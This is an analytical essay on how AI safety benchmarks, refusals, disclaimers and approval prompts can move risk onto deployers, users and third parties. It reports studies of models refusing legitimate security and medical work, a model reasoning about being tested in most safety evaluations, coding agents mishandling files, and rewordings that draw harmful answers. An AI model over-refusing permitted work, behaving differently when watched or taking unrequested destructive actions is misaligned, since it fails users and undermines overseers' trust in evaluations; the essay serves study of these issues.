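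Pass-or-fail scoring makes one kind of risk transfer easy to miss. If a new release makes ten fewer trivial errors and five more dangerous ones, its score improves. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and just 14 included a principled reason for where the lines were drawn. The test boundary matters most to buyers, because about two thirds of these benchmarks did not specify where it lies.

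Yu and colleagues also point out that a failure rate means little unless you know how often people make that kind of request. Suppose two companies' models get the same score, each giving a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous medical requests. One company runs a health app, where 1 in 1,000 messages is such a request, and the other runs a general assistant, where 1 in 10,000 is. Per million messages, the health app gives 20 harmful answers and the general assistant gives 2.

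The review gives a rarely used benchmark the same weight as one that every developer reports, so its percentages describe what researchers have built rather than what companies rely on. It also examines how benchmarks work but does not track what happened to the people who used the models, so it cannot show how much harm the gaps have caused or whether any provider exploited them.

### Evidence of intent and disclosure

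A provider may publish a score that doesn't match its customers' products because it tested its own product, or because it cannot test thousands of theirs. Showing that it meant to mislead them would require evidence of what it knew and chose. Internal records might show that it ran a test in two configurations and published only the better result, or dropped a test after a bad result. They might also show that staff chose to repair a prompt instead of the model because only the prompt would affect the published figure. In Anthropic's case, the published evidence suggests that the company did not mean to mislead, since it reported both scores and explained the difference.

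Whether downstream users knew about a gap is a separate question. Anthropic's advice to deployers appears in a report of more than 200 pages, which a small software company may never open. An investigator would want to check the sales material and the contract for which score the customer saw and whether anyone explained which safeguards that score assumed. The investigator could also run the provider's test on a sample of deployers' finished products. If the products scored close to 99.5%, the deployers had probably added safeguards. Scores nearer to 95% would suggest that the advice had not reached them, or that they had decided not to pay to follow it. End users are even less likely to know about a gap, because a person in distress who opens a company's chat app has no practical way to know which model it uses or what instructions the company has given it.

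## What can a clean test record hide when failures are rare?

Even a test of the exact product customers use can miss a failure that happens once in a million conversations. Investors face the same difficulty with a fund that sells insurance against stock market crashes. The fund collects premiums and shows steady gains until a crash, when its investors bear the losses.

### A fund that sells crash insurance

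Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, calculated how long a manager with no skill could keep up a good record in this way. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund sells options, here contracts that pay the buyers a total of $110 million if the market falls below a certain level during the year. The chance of that is 1 in 11, so a fair price for the options is $10 million, and the fund now holds $110 million.

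In ten cases out of 11, the market stays above the level and the fund gains 10%. In the other case, the fund owes everything it has, so the clients lose all their money. The average result is still $100 million, so the manager has added nothing.

The chance of ten good years in a row is (10/11)¹⁰, or 38.6%. More generally, a manager can multiply a fund by x, relative to what ordinary investments earn, with a probability of at least 1/x. The manager doesn't need to know anything about how skilled rivals get their returns.

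Hedge funds typically charge 1% to 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any gain above a benchmark. Foster and Young estimate that the unskilled manager can expect to earn more than $40 million over ten years if the annual charge is 2% and safe bonds pay 5%.

Delaying the bonus until the end doesn't solve the problem. If the fund survives, it grows to $352 million and the manager collects a $43 million bonus. The working paper gives this as the expected bonus, but with a 61% chance of a crash, the expected bonus is about $17 million. The manager also keeps the annual charges collected along the way.

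A penalty for losses works no better. Suppose managers must put down $10 million of their own money and forfeit it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager could have made $15.9 million by investing that money privately, so they will run the fund only for a fee above that. An unskilled manager has a 38.6% chance of getting the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, so they also come out ahead on average only if the fee is above $15.9 million. Any penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who don't mind risk therefore keeps out skilled ones too. In the published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate the two groups using past returns alone, so investors also need to see what the managers are holding.

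Foster and Young cite evidence that many funds investing in shares have returns like those from selling such options. This doesn't prove that the managers are cheating. Some may sincerely believe they can beat the market, but their clients lose the same amount either way.

Better statistics help only partly. The Sharpe ratio, a popular measure, divides a fund's average return above a safe rate by how much its returns vary. After ten identical good years in the example, returns have not varied, so the ratio is infinite. One crash then brings the average return, and therefore the ratio, down to zero. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) showed in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* that the strategy with the highest expected ratio gives up the largest gains and makes large losses more likely.

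A later paper from the same group, *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), shows that a measure immune to such manipulation exists under certain conditions. The measure resembles the average of a power utility function, which gives a large loss more weight than an equal gain. But it still uses past returns, so a fund that hasn't crashed yet can score well.

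An AI provider whose contracts cap its liability is in a similar position. It collects fees while nothing goes wrong, and others bear most of any rare, very large loss.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose every conversation with a chatbot has the same probability p of ending in a serious failure, and the result of one test doesn't affect another. The probability that n tests are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

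(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When a chatbot has no failures in 10,000 tests, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3 in 10,000. If people have 100 million conversations a day with it, the clean record is consistent with up to about 30,000 failures a day.

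The true number could also be zero, since 30,000 is an upper limit and not an estimate. But lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 300 million clean tests.

The 10,000 tests must also be independent. A company that asks 100 questions 100 times each gets 10,000 results, but it has sampled only 100 of the questions people might ask. Up to 3% of users' questions could still cause a failure every time.

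### When the tests don't resemble use

The rule of three also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. If the test leaves out a kind of conversation that makes up 1% of real use, the clean record doesn't show how often that kind fails. In the worst case, all of those conversations fail, and there are a million failures a day instead of 30,000.

Developers often choose difficult test questions, which helps them find faults but makes the failure rate hard to interpret. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried ordinary conversations instead. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

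They compared this with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, little better than chance. The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

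The simulation's largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one. Even a test built from real conversations can therefore be far off in estimating how often a failure occurs.

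The study also left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise and everyone using OpenAI's models through the API, so its forecasts may not hold for other companies' products. The sample was still too small to reliably catch the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but at 100 million conversations a day it would happen about ten times daily.

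### The same score with different victims

An average failure rate can also hide who suffers the failures. If a chatbot fails in 60 of every 100,000 conversations, the risk might be the same for everyone, or all 60 failures might be in the 1,000 conversations held in Welsh. The score is 0.06% in both cases, but in the second, 6% of the Welsh conversations fail.

A new release can then improve the average while making one group worse off, as in these invented figures:

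| Failures per 100,000 conversations | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 conversations in English | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 conversations in Welsh | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The overall failure rate has fallen by a third even though the risk to Welsh speakers has tripled. The same could happen to teenagers, or to nurses who ask about drug doses. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include only about 100 in Welsh. Even if none of those failed, the failure rate in Welsh could be as high as 3%. The company would need to run 10,000 tests in Welsh to give Welsh speakers the same assurance as the average user.

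Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that risk can be just as uneven between questions. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without using tricks to get around the safeguards. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next.

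| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same score on one try, but over many tries Llama gave harmful answers to more of the requests.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. When someone asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance was about one in a million. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, which asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently", it was 19%. A benchmark with only the first wording would have made the model look almost perfectly safe on this subject.

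Angell and colleagues compared wordings rather than groups of people, so they didn't show that any group bears more risk. But if people of different ages or professions phrase the same question differently, a model could easily treat those people differently.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

Repeating a question thousands of times reveals more than asking it once, but it is expensive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used the riskiest questions in a small test to predict how risky the worst questions in a much larger set would be. They first estimated each question's probability of producing a bad answer, even if it hadn't produced one yet. Then they measured how the highest probability grew as they added questions.

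They found that the logarithm of the highest failure probability among a set of questions roughly follows a power law in the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of questions grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a failure probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 will have one of 10⁻¹. A developer could thus use a test with no observed failures to forecast that a larger set of questions will include one that fails one time in ten.

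When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low.

These results are useful for a release decision, but they have limits. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific dangerous sentence because that is easy to calculate. A model could give the same instructions in many other words. The forecasts covered sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas a popular chatbot may handle billions of messages. The forecasts also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as testers, but attackers can change their questions once they learn what works.

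Angell and colleagues used another approach, importance sampling, to estimate the chance that each question would produce a harmful answer. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected answers from the altered version, and corrected for how much more likely it was than the original to give them. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times more likely than it would be from the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would probably have found no failures in 500 tries. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for similar accuracy, though it relied on another model to judge which answers were harmful.

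In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The models were small, and the events were artificial, with true probabilities the researchers could check. On the smaller model, about 95% of the estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of 16 of the true probability. An estimate of ten failures a day could therefore mean fewer than one or as many as 160.

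Such methods can also wrongly give a failure rate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing estimators sometimes do this for the rarest failures, or are consistently too high or too low. A company that published a false zero would give its customers the same false comfort as a short clean test. In newer work aimed at making the estimates more reliable, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the unaltered model and concentrate their sampling on half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

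### Has anyone moved the harm out of the sample?

A rare failure that a test misses may have been just as likely before the developer tried to improve the score. The fund manager, by contrast, creates the risk of a crash with the same trade that improves the record. Showing that this happens in AI would require evidence that efforts to raise a safety score made failures outside the test more likely.

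There is little evidence that reducing the failures a test measures shifts risk into rare ones. Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training can suppress harmful behaviour without removing it. If so, some harm remains, but the training hasn't made anyone worse off. Asgari and colleagues describe a trade-off between hallucinations and omissions, which is closer to such a shift, but omissions are common errors.

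Risk might also shift to users if a model can recognise when it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how its developers were overseeing it in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of safety tests, and in 0.12% of real conversations. But harm would shift to users only if training a model to do well on such tests also made it behave worse in real conversations, which the researchers didn't test.

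An experiment could show whether training a model for a benchmark shifts risk to questions outside it or leaves existing risk there unmeasured. Researchers would train two copies of the same model, only one of them for the benchmark, and estimate how often each fails on questions inside and outside it. If the benchmark-trained copy failed less often than the other inside the benchmark but more often outside it, the training would have shifted the risk. If only the failure rate inside the benchmark differed, the failures outside it would be unmeasured but not shifted there by the training. Angell and colleagues' method makes this experiment practical for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. For a closed model, the provider would have to run the experiment or give someone else that access.

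## Do refusals, warnings and requests for approval reduce harm or pass it to the user?

Safety tests often reward a model for refusing a dangerous request, adding a warning to its answer, or asking permission before it acts. These tests score only the model's output, not what the user does next. A user who gets a refusal still has a problem to solve, one who reads a warning still has to decide whether to trust the answer, and one who grants permission may get the blame if things go wrong.

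### Scoring refusals

A tester usually sends the model a list of requests and has a second model decide which replies are refusals. The judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) answers "yes" if the reply directly declines, for example by saying that the model isn't allowed to answer. The paper also has a finer scale, from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a refusal that also turns down safe requests on the subject, scolds the user or ends the conversation).

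A high refusal rate is good only if the refused requests are harmful. Refusing harmless requests is a fault that researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more questions like this one. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests would not detect this.

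Published rates of over-refusal vary widely. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept audio, using harmless requests that sound harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%, and models' rates changed with the system prompt. In Anthropic's own test, Fable 5.1's rate was at most 0.34%. The two tests are not comparable, because *AOR-Bench* used requests that were likely to confuse a model. Neither test measures how often models wrongly refuse ordinary users.

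A model can also refuse fewer harmless requests without letting more malicious ones through. A method in *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) achieved this by adjusting how a model chooses its next word, which cut refusals of harmless requests by about 10% on average.

### People who needed the answer

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 real examples from an American competition in which students defend computer networks. Leading models refused requests containing security-related words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (making a system harder to attack) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software.

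A student can reword the question, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated defender can't. If such refusals let an attacker in, the victims could include everyone whose data is on the network, so refusing doesn't always favour third parties over the user. The researchers counted refusals rather than break-ins, so their study doesn't show how much damage the refusals would do.

A refusal without an explanation gives the user the least information to act on. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 such replies from GPT-4o, and 72% of them were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." When people had written about something distressing, the refusal sometimes opened with sympathy. Newer models vary their refusals more and usually give reasons.

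### OpenAI's partial answers

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in OpenAI's earlier models, which learned to judge whether a request looked malicious. When a user asked in technical language how to set off a pyrotechnic material from a distance, o3 gave full instructions, but it refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

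The newer training judges the answer instead. One score, s, measures how well a reply keeps to OpenAI's safety policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is h × s. With invented scores, three possible replies to a dangerous request would earn the following:

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
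| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

OpenAI also relaxed its policy on illegal activity. A model may now give a general overview in cases where it previously would have refused, as long as the answer would not make harmful action materially easier.

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5 Thinking and o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on requests with both good and bad uses and by 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in that. Human reviewers then compared the models in each pair on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

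| | Trained to refuse | Trained to give safe partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

When the models gave unsafe answers, GPT-5's were usually less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, the model with the new training did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

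Although OpenAI tested its own method, the matched pair makes the gain in helpfulness fairly convincing. But the reviewers could judge only the text. GPT-5's answer to the pyrotechnics question gave no figures and advised the user to consult the safety standards and ask the manufacturer for data. A professional might find that useful but would still have to do the rest of the work.

### When refusing protects other people

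Refusing can be right even if it makes honest users lose time. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a detailed laboratory procedure. If refused, 999 of them would each lose £100 worth of time finding the information elsewhere, or £99,900 in total. The other person wants to make a weapon. If a full answer would add more than £99,900 to the expected harm to outsiders, refusing reduces total harm. If the weapon could do £1 trillion of damage, the answer would only have to raise the chance of that damage by 1 in 10 million. The refusal would then reduce total harm but also transfer some of it to the researchers, who lose time so that the public is safer.

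This argument holds only if the refusal stops or hinders the attacker, who might use a less protected model instead. It also doesn't apply when only the person asking is at risk, such as someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Refusing helps that person only if they then ask a pharmacist rather than guess.

Researchers could test whether refusals reduce harm or pass it to the user by randomly giving people with genuine tasks either a model that refuses or one that gives partial answers. They would record who finished, how long it took and what went wrong, and have testers posing as attackers try both models. Refusals would reduce harm if they prevented more damage by attackers than they caused to honest users. Organisers of a network-defence competition could also give teams different versions of a model and count the successful break-ins.

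### Medical disclaimers

When an AI system adds a warning, it still gives the answer but asks the user to treat it with caution. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often chatbots add warnings to medical answers. The researchers tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions that patients commonly search for, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from only one model, but the rate also fell in each later year.

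The study reports a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images such as mammograms, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the study's own breakdown. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, so a simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which is still a decline but a smaller one.

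Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model is not a medical professional or cannot give medical advice. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) also counted advice to see a doctor in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025, they sent 227 questions from real patients to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. More urgent cases received more urgent advice. Chatbots had therefore mostly stopped describing their own limits but still told people to see doctors.

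Advice to see a doctor is more useful than a general disclaimer because it tells the patient what to do, but it can also burden patients and doctors. Reis and colleagues classed about a third of the questions as low urgency, meaning online advice was enough at first. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 still mostly told these patients to see a professional. An unnecessary appointment takes up the patient's and the doctor's time, while the chatbot's answer looks cautious.

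*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) examined questions about back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers and 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert added none to their answers about images.

Even where disclaimers are common, they may not help readers identify which answers to doubt. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* checked whether disclaimers appeared more often for the eye problems on which the models gave more potentially harmful advice. For DeepSeek R1, the two were almost unrelated.

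### Do warnings change what people do?

The evidence that general warnings work is weak. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such warnings in clinical decision-making, which found that they did not work. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 medical conversations with a chatbot, seven of which included a disclaimer. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would get a second opinion. This is much weaker evidence than a trial, because the survey used imaginary situations and did not vary the disclaimers independently of the rest of the conversation.

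The survey also shows why a warning to check the answer may not be enough. After reading wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision, 36% of participants agreed that it was accurate and 42% disagreed. Professional training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 doctors could consult ChatGPT on invented cases after a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors given deliberately flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given correct ones.

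A disclaimer can increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that users may stop noticing a message they see on every answer, or take it as a sign of honesty. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, an earlier study of voice assistants and similar tools, one participant liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Another found the advice more credible without it.

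Giving people something to check works better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. Showing sources made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept both.

A warning helps users decide what to do if it is specific and they see it in time to act. A doctor who reads "This note may omit allergies, so check the patient's chart" knows what to check. "AI can make mistakes" is too vague to help the doctor find an error, but the company can still cite it in its defense after an accident. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* suggests that disclaimers may be necessary to protect AI companies from liability, but that inconsistent ones are unlikely to improve anyone's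 health.

AI companies have dropped medical disclaimers even though disclaimers can be useful to them. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, suggests that the companies wanted people to trust and use their products more. They may also have given up little legal protection, since their contracts already tell customers not to rely on the answers.

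To test whether a warning protects users or only transfers risk to them, researchers could give people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without the warning, and record which ones they act on. A protective warning would make people act on fewer wrong answers without putting them off nearly as many right ones. If behaviour stayed the same but the company's liability fell, the warning would only have transferred risk.

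### Asking before acting

An AI agent can pass a safety test by asking permission before a dangerous step, such as deleting a shared folder. It fails if it goes ahead without asking. Nobody tests whether a real user would have said no.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step. This high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do push back on some kinds of request.

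Anthropic had a research firm test 1,053 paid professionals. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the professionals refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

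This decline, known as approval fatigue, means that an agent can improve its test score while making its user less safe. Suppose an agent is about to run ten dangerous commands. One version asks for approval of eight of them and little else, so it scores 80%. A fresh reviewer who rejects 17% of the dangerous commands they see would stop 1.4 on average. Another version asks about all ten, scattered among hundreds of safe ones, and scores 100%, but a tired reviewer who rejects 5% would stop only 0.5. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly compares a safeguard that asks five times a day with one that asks 500 times, and argues that developers should treat human attention as a limited budget.

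Anthropic published its figures while explaining why it replaced approval prompts, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work might explain part of that gap. Still, the new figures contradict Anthropic's earlier claim, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that asking about every command and file change is "a safe default".

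Independent evidence supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script also approves everything in the script.

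People can also miss errors even when they try hard to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in real use, 74% of which depended mainly on people to evaluate the work. It also cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A deployer who chose between them on accuracy could therefore need a third more human checking.

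Measuring this would require an experiment close to Anthropic's. A deployer would insert harmless imitations of dangerous requests into its staff's ordinary work at random times, then record how many the staff stopped and how long all the checking took. Asking for approval protects people if it prevents more harm than automatically blocking the same actions would, after accounting for the reviewers' time. If staff approve nearly everything, the requests mainly create a record that someone agreed.

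Auto mode removes that record for many actions, but it doesn't settle who pays for any damage. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. It did not announce any compensation for damage from commands the classifier misses.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Elish argues that this can happen by accident or by design.

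One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators inferred from other instruments that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. But plant managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began, and the designers had left out a direct water-level indicator. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation.

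Partly automated driving puts the driver in a similar position. The car steers and brakes itself, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. The better the car drives, the less the driver has to do, and the harder it is to stay alert for the system's rare failures. Elish describes a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road with her bicycle. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and intervene, faced possible criminal charges when Elish was writing.

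### The Tesla verdict

In April 2019, a man in Florida was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car passed a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

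Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to cancel the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. A manufacturers' association argued that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of claimants' lawyers replied in a brief that such awards encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

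The central dispute is how much the car contributed to the driver's mistake. Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that on 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect. Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that the victims' side argues he had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash.

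The driver only partly fits Elish's idea, because he could have kept his eyes on the road. But if Tesla's marketing or design encouraged him to look away, blaming him alone would hide Tesla's part in the crash and might leave the victims without full compensation. The jury divided responsibility instead of treating him as the only cause, though the appeal could change that division.

One verdict can't show whether drivers in general are an effective safeguard. Researchers would have to compare injuries to everyone on the road, including pedestrians and people in other cars, with the system on and off in similar conditions. They could also have ordinary drivers use the system for an hour on a closed track, create a hazard the car would not handle, and record how many took over in time. Requiring the driver to watch would reduce harm if most of them did. Otherwise, the requirement would mainly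 determine who gets the blame.

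## How can a test or a rule stop risk from simply moving?

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. The provider of the underlying model releases a new version that declines more questions about doses. The provider's safety benchmark counts harmful answers, which fall from 40 to 20 per 100,000 questions. Declined questions rise from 1,000 to 5,000.

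The costs are invented. A harmful answer costs the customer £1,000, the pharmacy £300, the health service that treats the customer £200, and the provider £100. A declined question costs the customer £5 in lost time and risk of guessing wrong, the pharmacy £3 in staff time, and the health service £1.

| Expected harm per 100,000 questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | £4,000 | £2,000 | −£2,000 |
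| Pharmacy chain (deployer) | £15,000 | £21,000 | +£6,000 |
| Customers (end users) | £45,000 | £45,000 | £0 |
| Health service (third party) | £9,000 | £9,000 | £0 |
| Total | £73,000 | £77,000 | +£4,000 |

The benchmark result is twice as good, but the total cost is slightly higher. The customers' row obscures a large change, in which 20 fewer people get seriously bad advice and 4,000 more get no advice. A regulator might still reasonably prefer this outcome, but could not make the choice from the benchmark alone.

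The result also depends on how much a declined question costs everyone combined, a figure few people would think to collect. The new version raises the total only if that cost is more than £8, and here it is £9.

### Finding the numbers

Filling in such a table for a real product takes several kinds of evidence, and different organisations hold them.

| Evidence | What it would show | Who has it in 2026 |
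|---|---|---|
| Scores with and without safeguards | How much protection depends on filters and instructions | Providers; Anthropic publishes both for some tests |
| Tests of the deployer's version | Harmful answers in the finished product | Deployers that run such tests, and researchers in one-off studies |
| Incident reports | How often a bad answer injures someone | EU and Californian authorities, for certain serious incidents at the largest developers |
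| Complaints | Problems that customers notice | Deployers and providers, mostly in private |
| Correction costs | Staff time spent checking and repairing | Deployers, in their call and payroll records |
| Follow-up of people whose questions the model declined | Whether they found help, guessed or gave up | Usually nobody |

The provider could get much of the missing evidence by first releasing the new version to a random half of its pharmacy customers and comparing the two groups' complaints and staff hours for a month. If calls to pharmacists rose only where the chatbot had changed, the new version would be the likely cause. If the release wasn't randomized, a researcher could compare pharmacies that upgraded early with those that waited, but the early ones might differ in other ways.

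A regulator that can see where all the risk falls still needs a rule that makes the provider care about the risk to others. Banking regulators have tried several such rules since the financial crisis.

### Making the seller keep a share

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the sponsor of a securitisation, the firm that pools the loans and sells the securities, to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. It also forbids the sponsor from paying someone else to take that share. The sponsor can keep either 5% of every class of security (a vertical interest) or the securities that take the first losses (a horizontal interest).

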